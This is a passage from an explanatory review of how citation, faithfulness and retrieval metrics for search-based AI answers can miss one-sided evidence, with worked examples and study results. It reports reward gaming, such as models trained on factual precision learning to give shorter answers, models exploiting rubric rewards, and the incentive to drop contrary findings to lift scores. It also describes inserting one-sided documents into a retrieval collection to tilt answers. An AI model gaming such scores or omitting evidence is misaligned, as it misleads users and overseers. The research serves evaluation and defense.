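Deleting an unsupported statement raises citation recall if at least one supported statement remains. With *k* supported statements out of *n*, the score goes from *k*/*n* to *k*/(*n* − 1). If the deleted statement had only failed citations, precision rises too.

Suppose the model behind Answer A had added "Trial 6 found no benefit", citing a report that says only that the difference "did not reach statistical significance". A strict checker could reject the sentence, since failing to show a benefit is weaker than finding none. Recall and precision would then both be 4/5. Deleting the sentence, which is the answer's one contrary finding, would restore both to 4/4. Rewording it to match the report would be a better repair but would produce the same scores.

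A similar calculation applies before a sentence is written. If *k* of an answer's *n* sentences pass and a new sentence has probability *q* of passing, adding it changes expected recall to (*k* + *q*)/(*n* + 1), which is lower than before whenever *q* is less than *k*/*n*. If recall is already 100 percent, adding any sentence that might fail lowers expected recall.

Whether systems lose findings this way is a separate, empirical question. The closest thing to a demonstration is a shortcut that Gao and colleagues tested on ALCE, which used the first two sentences of the top passage as the answer and cited that passage. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7 percent, far above ChatGPT's scores, even though the answers contained only 18.9 percent of the expected facts, compared with ChatGPT's 40.4 percent. Gao and colleagues take this as a reason to report correctness alongside citation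 scores, and correctness does expose the shortcut on these questions. But they did not remove a finding from an existing answer, and the questions were not about disputed evidence.

There is also evidence that correct material can be hard to cite. On the Reddit questions, ChatGPT covered 18.6 percent of the reference claims when answering from memory, but only 12.0 percent when given passages. When a program then searched for sources to match the answers from memory, citation recall was only 15.5 percent. Chen and colleagues warn that sentences without support in one set of documents may still be true, because valid answers can rest on different documents. They also found that the last sentence of an answer is much less likely to have support than earlier ones. Writers often put their overall judgment there, so cutting weakly supported endings could remove the sentence that weighs the evidence.

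Other results are evidence against a simple trade-off. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On the ambiguous questions, recall rose from 73.6 to 84.8 percent, while correctness barely changed, from 40.4 to 40.2. On the Reddit questions, correctness fell from 12.0 to 11.4. Human raters found a smaller gain in citation quality than the automatic score showed, so part of the improvement was probably specific to the checker.

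Hirsch and colleagues came closest to testing omission when they told AI-Q's orchestrator "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." Over 50 tasks, citation recall rose from 64.5 to 69.6 percent and precision from 87.6 to 91.0, each with a standard error of two to four points. The orchestrator could have complied by finding sources for its claims or by dropping them, and the reported scores don't distinguish between the two. DeepResearch Bench's quality score stayed at 52.6, which makes a large loss of content unlikely, but losing a single contrary trial would affect that score only if the judge's criteria covered it. Comparing the reports' claims before and after the instruction would show whether any were dropped, and whether those losses favored one side.

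## Automated faithfulness scores

Citation scores apply only to answers with citations. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved passages support, whether or not the answer cites them. A language model can do the whole calculation, so developers can score thousands of answers without annotators. Es, James and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version in *Ragas*, a toolkit for developers who have no reference answers.

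### How Ragas computes faithfulness

Ragas prompts a language model twice. The first prompt contains the question and the answer, and tells the model to turn each sentence into one or more short statements. The second contains those statements and the retrieved passages, and the model writes a brief explanation and a yes-or-no verdict for each statement. The score is

faithfulness = statements that the model judges supported / statements in the answer.

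Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the toolkit's current documentation page, gives an example in which the retrieved passage says that Einstein was German-born and gives his date of birth as 14 March 1879. The answer says that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The model splits the answer into two statements, one about the place and one about the date. The passage supports only the first, so the score is 1/2, whereas the whole answer would fail under the original AIS rule.

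The score can change with how the model splits an answer into statements. Suppose an answer says "Trials 1 to 4 found a benefit, and the treatment is safe", and the retrieved passages support the trial results but don't mention safety. The score is 1/2 if the model puts all four tr
ial results in one statement, and 4/5 if it writes one statement per trial.

Es and colleagues tested the score on 50 questions about recent events, each based on a Wikipedia page. ChatGPT answered every question once with the page's introduction and once without it, and people chose the more faithful answer. Ragas scores favored the answer people chose 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10. This was a fairly easy test, because one answer in each pair had no source behind it. *ragR* (2026), which describes a version of Ragas for the R programming language,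 compares its judge with two people on three document collections. The judge and the people generally agreed, but the score is meant to identify unsupported statements, and the gaps between them were larger on that task.

In the twenty-trial example, Answers A and B both score 4/4. The judge reads the report of trial 6 when it scores Answer A, because the search returned it, but that report doesn't contradict the answer's claims about trials 1 to 4. If the answer had been "The treatment works", trial 6 could have counted against it, which is an improvement on AutoAIS and its maximum. The shared context could also mislead a lenient judge into accepting "Most trials found a benefit", because that is true of four of the five retrieved reports. As with AIS, the trials that the search missed can't affect the score.

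### FActScore and newer tools

Researchers were already splitting text into small facts before Ragas. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the share of "atomic facts" in a long text that a knowledge source supports. The checker looks up its own evidence instead of relying on the passages used to write the text, so it can catch an error that those passages repeat. Two later methods, SAFE and VeriScore, work the same way.

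All three measure precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that such methods mostly cannot calculate recall reliably, because it is hard to find every relevant fact for a question. Every statement in Answer A is true, so a perfect checker with access to all twenty trials would still give it 100 percent.

Newer tools have mainly made the judging stricter or reduced the compute it needs. Ragas now lets developers replace the language model in the second step with HHEM-2.1-Open, a small classifier trained to detect unsupported text. Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026) built *RAGVUE*, which gives a claim no credit unless its names and dates match the retrieved text exactly. On 100 synthetic answers, many of them deliberately bad, its strict score averaged 0.40 and Ragas faithfulness averaged 0.52. RAGVUE can also repeat a test with several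 judges and report how far their scores diverge, though its developers caution that judges can give similar scores and still share a bias.

RAGVUE also scores retrieval coverage. A model lists the aspects of a question, using only the question itself, and the score is the share of those aspects that at least one retrieved passage addresses. If a user asked about a drug's benefits and side effects, the score would be lower for a search that found evidence only on the benefits. For "Does the treatment work?" the list might have a single entry, which the report of trial 1 would cover. Even if the model added "evidence against the treatment" to the list, trial 6 alone would be enough for a perfect score.

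### Context precision and context recall

Ragas now has four core measures: faithfulness, answer relevance, context precision and context recall. For answer relevance, a model writes questions that the answer could be replying to and compares them with the actual question. Context precision and context recall score retrieval, and a developer might expect from their names that they would reveal an unrepresentative retrieved set.

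Context precision is about ranking. Ragas' *Context Precision* defines it as

context precision = Σ (precision at *k* × *v_k*) / relevant passages retrieved,

where *v_k* is 1 if the passage in position *k* is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and precision at *k* is the relevant share of the first *k* passages. A model decides what is relevant by comparing each passage with a reference answer or, if there is none, with the system's own response.

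Judging passages against the response rewards a search for agreeing with the answer. Answer A makes no use of trial 6, so a judge would probably mark that report irrelevant. With the passages in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, context precision is 1. If the search had put trial 6 first, the score would be

(1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5) / 4 ≈ 0.68.

The search would lose a third of its score for putting the only contrary trial where the model was most likely to notice it.

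Context recall looks much more like the missing check. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* calls it essential in high-stakes applications, on the grounds that it ensures a system retrieves all necessary information. The definition in Ragas' *Context Recall* is narrower:

context recall = claims in the reference answer that the retrieved set supports / claims in the reference answer.

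"Necessary" therefore means whatever the author of the reference answer included. For the five reports behind Answer A, the score depends entirely on that author:

| Reference answer | Claims | Context recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trials 1, 2, 3 and 4 each found a benefit | 4 | 4/4 |
| Trials 1 to 5 each found a benefit | 5 | 4/5 |
| 5 of 20 trials found a benefit | 1 | 0/1 |
| The result of each of the 20 trials | 20 | 5/20 |

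A reference written by someone who knew only the first four favourable trials would give the search a perfect score. If the writer knew all five, the developer would go looking for trial 5, and adding it would make the retrieved set more lopsided. The reference that gives the overall count shows that evidence is missing, because five trial reports can't establish what twenty trials found.

But context recall does not identify the better selection. If the system behind Answer B had retrieved only the four reports it cites, it would also score 0/1 against the overall count, and 4/20 against the full list, slightly worse than the system behind Answer A. With a complete reference, context recall is a form of evidence recall and does not measure proportions. It also gives the search credit for retrieving trial 6, even though Answer A leaves that trial out.

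The judge can make mistakes here too. In one example in the documentation, the reference answer says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the only retrieved passage says that Paris is the capital of France. The listed score is 1.0, even though the passage doesn't mention the tower. The judge may have relied on its own knowledge. If it did the same with a medical reference answer, it would count evidence as retrieved when the search hadn't found it.

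### Checks for sufficient evidence

Another line of work tests whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. Unlike AIS, which requires a particular answer to evaluate, this test needs only the question and the passages. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in and the passages say only that he lives in Paris, the context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a passage about his weekend train to Marseille makes it sufficient.

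Joren and colleagues class a context as insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. They count a context as sufficient even if the answer in it is wrong, because the check has to work before anyone knows the correct answer. A language model applied the definition correctly to 93 percent of 115 hand-labelled cases.

In the twenty-trial example, the check could stop the better search and pass the worse one. The retrieved set behind Answer A has four favourable reports and one null report, and a judge could reasonably call it inconclusive. If the search had returned trial 5 instead of trial 6, all five reports would agree, and the same judge would probably call the set sufficient.

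*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) labels an answer supported, refuted or insufficient, where "insufficient" covers both missing evidence and unresolved conflict within the retrieved set. A classifier first compares each claim with each passage. SURE-RAG then combines the highest support, the highest refutation, the amount of disagreement and several other features into one decision. It does this because taking only the highest score would let one favourable passage determine the label, and averaging would let neutral passages obscure a decisive refutation.

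Qiu and colleagues built 4,026 examples from multi-step questions for training, tuning and testing. On the test set, SURE-RAG scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for averaging. On a subset, an uncalibrated version of SURE-RAG scored 0.90 and GPT-4o scored 0.73. GPT-4o did better on a separate collection of more natural answers, scoring 0.74 at spotting unsafe answers, compared with 0.33 for SURE-RAG.

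These results provide little evidence about conflict. The test cases have complete, partial, loosely related or irrelevant evidence, or evidence that refutes an altered answer, but no category mixes passages for and against the same answer. Removing the conflict feature left the score almost unchanged. Real conflicts also seem hard to recognise. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the second round of the fact-checking competition *AVeriTeC* scored above 0.1 on the "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" classes.

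Even a perfect conflict detector could check only the retrieved passages. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) describes a check that rejects an answer if it takes one side of an unresolved conflict between retrieved passages without disclosing the conflict. If the check treated trial 6 as conflicting with the favourable trials, it could reject Answer A, which none of the scores above would do. The obvious fix is to add that trial 6 found no benefit. The answer would then report four favourable trials and one null trial, although the pool contains three times as many null trials as favourable ones.

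Checking sufficiency is still useful in practice. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 language models to abstain when the evidence was inadequate. The models still answered 40.0 to 99.3 percent of the questions with insufficient evidence, depending on the model.

### Equal faithfulness to right and wrong papers

Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, measured faithfulness while varying the quality of the sources. The study used a four-billion-parameter language model, small enough for a laptop, and 63 tasks based on real machine-learning papers. Each paper's title and abstract became a research question, and the papers in its reference list became the "gold" sources that a good report should cite. The collection held 1,062 documents, including every gold source, so if a report omitted one, either the search or the model had missed it.

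Chaganti gave the model either the papers that a search returned or the gold papers, and varied how many characters of each source the model could read. An entailment model then judged whether each cited source supported the claim it was cited for.

| Sources | Characters per source | Faithfulness | Share of gold papers cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 |
| Gold | 400 | 0.367 | 0.625 |
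| Retrieved | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 |
| Gold | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.604 |

With short extracts, reports based on retrieved papers scored higher for faithfulness than those based on gold papers, although they cited far fewer of the right sources. With longer extracts, the two scored the same. A second judge scored the reports based on gold papers slightly higher, at 0.65 to 0.61. Most of the missing gold papers were missed by the search, which found 43 percent of them. The model cited more than 90 percent of the gold papers that the search found.

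Faithfulness here is measured against whatever the model cited, so a system can score as well with the wrong papers as with the right ones. The scores were not high. A score of 0.58 means that about 42 percent of cited claims lacked support. Chaganti tested one small model with one random seed and did not compare the judges' ratings with human ratings. A reference list also reflects its authors' habits and may be one-sided.

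Chaganti recommends reporting faithfulness together with the share of gold papers cited, and multiplying the two to get a score called trustworthy coverage. At 1,500 characters, the score is 0.22 for retrieved papers and 0.33 for gold ones, a difference that faithfulness alone does not show. In the twenty-trial example, both answers would score 1 × 4/20 = 0.2 if all twenty trials were the gold set.

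### Supported answers and correct answers

*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) separates choosing pages from reading them. It describes an entry in a competition where systems had to find the right papers among 27,487, cite the page that held the answer, and answer the question. An early version of the system ranked each paper's pages with BM25 and gave the top four to a language model.

Chauhan examined 97 pairs of a question and a correctly retrieved paper. On average, the four pages given to the model included 52.6 percent of those that annotators had marked as evidence. In 52 pairs, the model received at least one marked page. It cited a location in 48 of these and named the right page in 45. In the remaining 45 pairs, it received no marked page. It could return nothing, but did so only 14 times. It cited a wrong page 24 times and, helped by a list of the paper's tables and figures, a right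 one 7 times.

The model interpreted the text it received well, so improving its comprehension would have helped little. Chauhan solved the problem by supplying the whole paper, typically about 19,000 tokens (word fragments). That works for one paper, but a system answering from a large literature still has to select which text to supply.

Chauhan then had the same model audit the answers, using only the text of the pages they cited. It found support for 39 of 67.

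| Correct answers | Supported by cited pages | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 22 of 25 (88%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Free-form | 8 of 14 (57%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

Chauhan concludes that groundedness was close to independent of correctness on this data, though the groups are too small to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. The model may have remembered some of the papers from training and so answered correctly without support. It could also read images of tables while answering, whereas the audit used only extracted text, so some answers marked unsupported may have had good evidence. Most of the questions were lookups with one right answer. If support is a weak guide to correctness even for these, a high faithfulness score is a poor reason to trust an answer that has to weigh twenty trials.

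### Faithfulness as a threshold or a reward

Developers can also use the score to block answers that fall below a threshold or to train a model to score higher. Chauhan calculated that withholding every unsupported multiple-choice answer would cut accuracy from 90.2 to 53.7 percent. The competition counts a blank as a wrong answer, so the lower figure reflects the correct answers withheld but gives no credit for avoiding wrong ones.

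Chaganti's study has the most direct evidence that a threshold can narrow an answer. In a separate test with shorter reports, a filter deleted claims that a checker found unsupported. Faithfulness rose from 0.437 to 0.689, but the share of gold papers cited fell from 0.385 to 0.267, a loss of almost a third. Rewriting weak claims or attaching new citations to them had similar effects. Deleting some of the citations was justified, since the proportion of citations that pointed to gold papers rose from 0.70 to 0.77.

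Higher faithfulness does not always require this tradeoff. When Chaganti let the model read more of each retrieved source, faithfulness rose from 0.446 to 0.581, the share of gold papers cited barely changed, and the reports made slightly more claims.

Training can produce a similar narrowing. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report that a model rewarded only for factual precision learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers, because one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. They had to guard against this even in a simpler training method, by pairing only example answers of similar length, because more factual answers tended to be shorter.

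Their solution was a reward with three parts:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*W*,

where *T* is the number of claims in the answer, *F* is the number that a web-searching checker finds to be supported, and *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weight of detail and overall quality. The last term is there because an early model, asked who Leon Wildes was, called him an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. With the full reward, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23 percentage points across six benchmarks, and answers contained 23 percent more supported facts.

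The reward for detail depends on the number of facts, whichever side they favour. Answers A and B both have *F* = *T* = 4, so they score the same on the first two terms. Adding trial 5 to Answer A would change those terms by as much as adding a null trial. Only the judge's preference could separate the two answers, and only if the judge had information about the missing trials or favoured answers that included them.

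In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) found no such trade-off when they rewarded search agents for faithfulness. They use the term more broadly, to cover both whether the agent's reasoning uses what it retrieved and whether its answer follows from that reasoning. Both improved over a comparable agent, and accuracy did not fall. But the questions had short factual answers, which have little room to become narrower.

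None of these studies recorded whether the lost papers or facts disagreed with the ones that remained. They show that pressure to raise a support score can make answers narrower, but they provide no direct evidence that it makes answers one-sided.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes models that learned to exploit a reward based only on covering the items on a grading rubric. Its remedy was a precision term that requires each part of an answer to be correct and necessary, using the rubric to guide what counts as necessary. In the twenty-trial question, a model would gain by reporting the null trials if the rubric included them, but the precision term could penalise it for mentioning trial 6 if the rubric listed only the benefits.

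## An experiment with true but one-sided documents

The support scores described so far don't record which side of a dispute an answer takes. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Factual Yet One-Sided* by adding well-sourced but one-sided documents to a collection and tracking how a system's answers to 210 disputed questions changed.

### The added documents

The questions cover 42 topics, such as electronic voting machines and the sale of birth control without a prescription. The original collection held 51,898 documents. On the disputed topics, it included nearly equal numbers of supporting and opposing passages (738 and 740) from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on public controversies.

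A language model wrote 588 more documents from ProCon material, seven for each side of each topic. Two people checked 252 of them, three from each group of seven. After a second look at flagged documents and a ruling on disagreements, all 252 passed, meaning that the supplied sources supported every verifiable claim and each document clearly argued for the intended side. The annotators checked claims against the sources, so an error in the ProCon material could have passed too.

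Yang and colleagues added two, four, five or seven documents per topic, always on one side. On average, these made up 6.4 to 18.9 percent of a topic's ProCon documents. Even the largest addition, 294 documents, was less than 0.6 percent of the whole collection. The search step then passed five documents to Claude Opus 4.8, which had to answer in three to five sentences using only those documents. With the largest addition, an average of 1.7 of the five were added documents when the additions argued in favour, and 1.4 when they argued against. Added documents therefore made up about a third of the documents the model received, more than their share of the topic's ProCon documents.

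### The stance score

Another model, GPT-5 mini, classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The stance score is the average over the *n* valid answers:

stance score = (1/*n*) Σ *v*, where *v* is +1 for a supporting answer, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an opposing one.

Yang and colleagues left out refusals and blocked answers because counting them as 0 would make a system look neutral whenever it failed to answer. The table gives the scores with 95 percent confidence intervals.

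| Added share of topic documents | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 (0.014 to 0.215) | −0.129 (−0.234 to −0.019) |
| 11.9% | +0.230 (0.124 to 0.335) | −0.197 (−0.301 to −0.086) |
| 14.4% | +0.297 (0.187 to 0.409) | −0.234 (−0.343 to −0.119) |
| 18.9% | +0.373 (0.260 to 0.483) | −0.325 (−0.429 to −0.215) |

A score of +0.373 means that supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 78 among 209 valid answers. The scores moved further from zero with each increase in the share of added documents, and all eight intervals exclude zero. A better baseline than zero, however, is +0.043, the system's score with the original collection. The smallest addition of supporting documents raised the score only to +0.115, so the evidence for an effect comes mainly from the larger additions and the steady trend.

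The prompt may have contributed to the shift because it barred the model from refusing or saying that the documents were insufficient. A system with more freedom might have hedged more. GPT-5 mini's classification of the answers seems fairly reliable, since it matched the reference labels on 45 of 50 answers. However, all 50 came from the original collection, and an author produced the reference labels by reviewing a model's suggestions.

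Yang and colleagues repeated the test at the 18.9 percent share with models from four other companies:

| Model | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 (0.238 to 0.505) | −0.424 (−0.514 to −0.328) |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 (0.204 to 0.426) | −0.095 (−0.188 to 0.000) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 (0.321 to 0.543) | −0.353 (−0.454 to −0.252) |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 (0.357 to 0.614) | −0.314 (−0.435 to −0.191) |

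Gemma's result is the weakest, with a score of only −0.095 when the added documents argued against. The study gives no scores for these four models on the original collection, so it is unclear whether the opposing documents had little effect on Gemma or its answers already leaned towards support before they were added.

### How models weigh conflicting documents

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had already tested what makes a model favor one document over another. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, they gave models pairs of web paragraphs that answered the same question in opposite ways. Most of the models tended to give the answer from the paragraph more relevant to the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect on a paragraph's influence, or even reduced it. Those models are now old, and a pair of paragraphs can't show how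 a model treats an uneven set of documents.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested four models on 1,635 disputed questions with about nine documents each. The models' answers agreed with the majority of the documents 68 to 73 percent of the time. That agreement is weak evidence that the models chose an answer because most documents supported it. The documents reversed a model's initial answer on only 10 to 22 percent of questions, so many of the answers would probably have matched the majority without the documents.

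Repeating one document in different words also changed models' answers. When every document opposed a model's initial answer, paraphrases of a single document reversed it in 70 to 77 percent of cases, compared with 63 to 68 percent for distinct documents. However, it took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases to reverse an answer, and the advantage of paraphrases shrank when the model had already seen evidence on both sides.

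*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled test, which kept the same 160 words in the same order and changed only whether the model received them as one record or four. Splitting one source's text into four records raised the relative probability of the answer that source favoured by 10 to 33 percentage points. The four models tested were small, with at most about eight billion parameters, but the result suggests that such models partly count records instead of weighing their content. In the twenty-trial example, a journal article, a press release and a news story about trial 1 could together have more influence than a single report of trial 6.

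An uneven number of supporting documents can also lead a model to omit a correct answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes a test on questions with two correct answers, in which every document was accurate. One answer always had one supporting document, while the other had one to three. Standard methods performed up to 8 percent worse as the imbalance grew, apparently because the model more often left out the answer with less support.

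Even when the documents are evenly split, a model's answer can depend on their order. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six models on biomedical questions with one correct and one contradictory document. Reversing the order of the two documents changed 11 to 25 percent of the answers.

### A quota and an instruction

Yang and colleagues corrected the skew by changing which documents the model received. A small classifier labels the top 20 search results as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the question. The system then selects the top two supporting documents, the top two opposing ones and one neutral one. If a category has too few documents, the system searches down to rank 50, then fills any remaining places in rank order. It also adds a warning to the prompt that the documents may be unbalanced, with an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

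The classifier doesn't need to know which documents someone has added. It labelled 90.5 percent of the added documents correctly, on topics that it had not seen in training. To separate the effects of the quota and the instruction, Yang and colleagues tested each alone at the two highest shares:

| Documents added | No correction | Instruction only | Quota only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
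| Supporting, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposing, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

The quota accounted for most of the effect. Instructing a model to weigh both sides doesn't supply documents that the search left out. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports another limit to instructions. The 13 models it tested generally preferred a claim from a government source to a conflicting one from social media, until the social media claim appeared twice. Telling the models not to let repetition influence their choice weakened its effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original preference.

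With the quota and the instruction together, the intervals included zero for all four shares in both directions, but at the 6.4 percent share the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The four other models' scores also moved towards zero, although small supporting scores of +0.045 to +0.063 remained when the added documents argued in favour.

The quota depends on the classifier's labels. For one question about electronic voting machines, two documents supported the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier labelled both as opposing, apparently because of their negative tone. The model therefore received four supporting documents and one neutral one, and its answer still supported the machines. At the highest share, at least one of the five selected documents was mislabelled for 23 to 30 percent of questions.

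### Why varied content was not enough

Many search systems already try to avoid handing the model five versions of the same text. A common method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), builds the set one document at a time. At each step it picks the document *d* with the highest value of

λ × similarity(*d*, question) − (1 − λ) × highest similarity(*d*, any document already chosen).

MMR's constant λ sets the balance between relevance and variety, and Yang and colleagues used 0.5. They compared MMR with the quota alone at the 18.9 percent share. When the added documents argued against, the score was −0.148 with MMR and +0.038 with the quota. When they argued in favour, the scores were +0.197 and +0.153, too close to tell apart.

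MMR let through slightly fewer added documents than the quota did (0.90 versus 0.99 per question in the opposing case), but the answers were more skewed with MMR. The original ProCon documents also take sides, so a document that replaces an added one may not argue for the other side.

The formula has no term for stance. Two reports that favour a treatment can differ greatly in content if one covers elderly patients in hospital and the other teenagers at home. Reports of trials 1 and 6 might be almost identical except that trial 1 found a benefit and trial 6 found none. A rule that rewards variety could then keep the two favourable reports and drop trial 6 as a near-duplicate.

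### Whether the skewed answers were faithful

Yang and colleagues argue that an answer can faithfully restate one-sided documents and still score well on Ragas. This follows from the definition of faithfulness, but they did not measure faithfulness on the skewed answers. In their closest measurement, GPT-5.4 rated how well the sources supported each answer on the original collection. The average was 4.81 out of 5 without the correction and 4.79 with it, which suggests the correction did not reduce support much.

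The skewed answers were probably also well supported, since the prompt required the model to ground every claim in the documents. But most of the five documents still came from the original collection, and a strict judge could have rejected an unqualified conclusion that some of them contradicted. Scoring the same answers for both faithfulness and stance at each share would resolve this. If the argument is right, faithfulness would stay roughly level while the stance score moved from +0.115 to +0.373.

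### What an average of zero can hide

In the twenty-trial example, a judge would probably score Answer A as +1 and Answer B as −1, so the stance score can distinguish two answers that faithfulness cannot. But the score is averaged across answers, so a system that gave 105 supporting and 105 opposing answers would score 0, the same as one that gave 210 neutral answers. Reporting the number of answers in each class would reveal the difference.

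On the original collection, the full correction barely changed the average stance score, from +0.043 to +0.033. But GPT-5.4's average rating for how well the answers covered the relevant arguments rose from 4.00 to 4.51 out of 5, and two human raters also saw an improvement on a smaller sample. Some of the uncorrected answers had evidently left out arguments even though their average stance score was close to zero. The instruction to weigh both sides may account for part of the gain in coverage. A stance score of zero is also a poor target when the evidence itself leans one way, as it does in the twenty trials.

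Because Yang and colleagues controlled which documents entered the collection, they can attribute the shift in stance to those documents. But the added documents were all short, at 45 to 82 words, and a model had written them. The study also used only one search method and only English text.

Arguments written by people can shift answers too. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) put ProCon arguments and quotations on 107 issues directly into the prompts of nine models. The models changed their stance on many issues when the arguments favoured one side. However, in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95 percent of the model's answers took the same side before it saw any arguments. On some issues, entirely one-sided arguments had no effect. An average shift can therefore combine large changes on some questions with none on others. In both studies the researchers chose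 the one-sided material, so neither measures how one-sided ordinary search results are.

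## An audit of one-sided answers from search engines and research agents

Public search products pick their own evidence from the live web. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine of these products, four search engines that write a short answer and five deep research agents, for both support and balance.

The researchers asked each system 303 questions. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135 of them, including one about the main models used in computational hydrology. The other 168, disputed questions from ProCon, tend to assume one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

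### Two matrices and a flag

A language model splits each answer into statements and marks which are relevant to the question. For disputed questions, it also labels each statement as for, against or neutral towards the view that the question implies. The audit then builds two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source that the system listed:

- In the citation matrix *C*, *C_ij* is 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*, and 0 otherwise.
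- In the factual-support matrix *S*, *S_ij* is 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*, whether or not the statement cites it.

Browser scripts collected the citations. A language model filled in the second matrix by checking statements against the text of the sources, which took about 80,000 judgments. Three of the audit's scores follow from the matrices:

citation accuracy = Σ (*C_ij* × *S_ij*) / Σ *C_ij*

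citation thoroughness = Σ (*C_ij* × *S_ij*) / Σ *S_ij*

unsupported statements = relevant statements whose row in *S* is all zeros / relevant statements

Citation accuracy is a form of citation precision. Thoroughness is the share of available supporting links that the answer cites. A statement with a wrong citation can still count as supported if another listed source backs it.

In the paper's worked example, an answer has five sources and seven statements, six of them relevant. It makes seven citations, four of them correct, so accuracy is 4/7. The support matrix contains ten 1s, so thoroughness is 4/10. One of the six relevant statements has no supporting source, so the unsupported share is 1/6.

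The measure of balance uses the labels instead of the matrices. An answer to a disputed question is one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against. In the twenty-trial example, both answers have perfect matrix scores, but only Answer A counts as one-sided.

### Results from August 2025

The table gives the results for the five research agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search, as of 27 August 2025. All figures except those in the last column are percentages.

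| System | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 | 142 |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 | 53 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1 | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 | 30 |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 17.9 | 35 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 | 24 |
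| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 | 37 |

Well-supported answers can still be one-sided. GPT-5 deep research's statements were by far the best supported, yet more than half of its answers to disputed questions were one-sided. YouChat and Perplexity gave one-sided answers equally often, although their shares of unsupported statements differed by 23 percentage points.

The support scores cover all 303 questions, but the one-sided rate covers only the 168 disputed ones, so these figures don't rule out that GPT-5's one-sided answers had worse support than its other answers. About 92 of its 303 answers were one-sided. If every answer counts equally and all the unsupported statements were in those 92, their average unsupported share would be about 41 percent, so most of their statements would still have had support.

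The results do not show a trade-off between support and balance, and GPT-5 deep research did best on both. Across the six systems, the correlation between unsupported statements and one-sided answers is 0.46, so systems with worse support tended to be more one-sided. The correlation falls to 0.01 without GPT-5 deep research, and six systems are too few to establish a relationship in either direction.

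Cautious wording did not guarantee balance either. In the audit, an answer counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and its language received the highest confidence rating. None of Copilot's answers were overconfident by this definition, even though almost all were one-sided. Among the short-answer engines, Perplexity was one-sided on more than 83 percent of disputed questions and used very confident language in over 90 percent of its answers.

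### How reliable the figures are

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared the automated judge with people and found correlations of 0.62 on 100 support judgments and 0.72 on 100 confidence ratings. They report no such comparison for the for-and-against labels, so the reliability of the one-sided rates is unknown. The audit left out about 15 percent of the web pages because they were behind paywalls or otherwise unreadable, so a statement that relied on one of them would count as unsupported.

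The paper is also inconsistent in places. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3 percent in the table but 40.3 percent in the text. The default judge is GPT-5 in the main text but GPT-4 in an appendix. The formula for "uncited sources" divides the number of cited sources by the number listed, which is the opposite of what the name means. Four of the six one-sided rates, including GPT-5's, don't match any whole number of answers out of 168, so some answers may have been missing.

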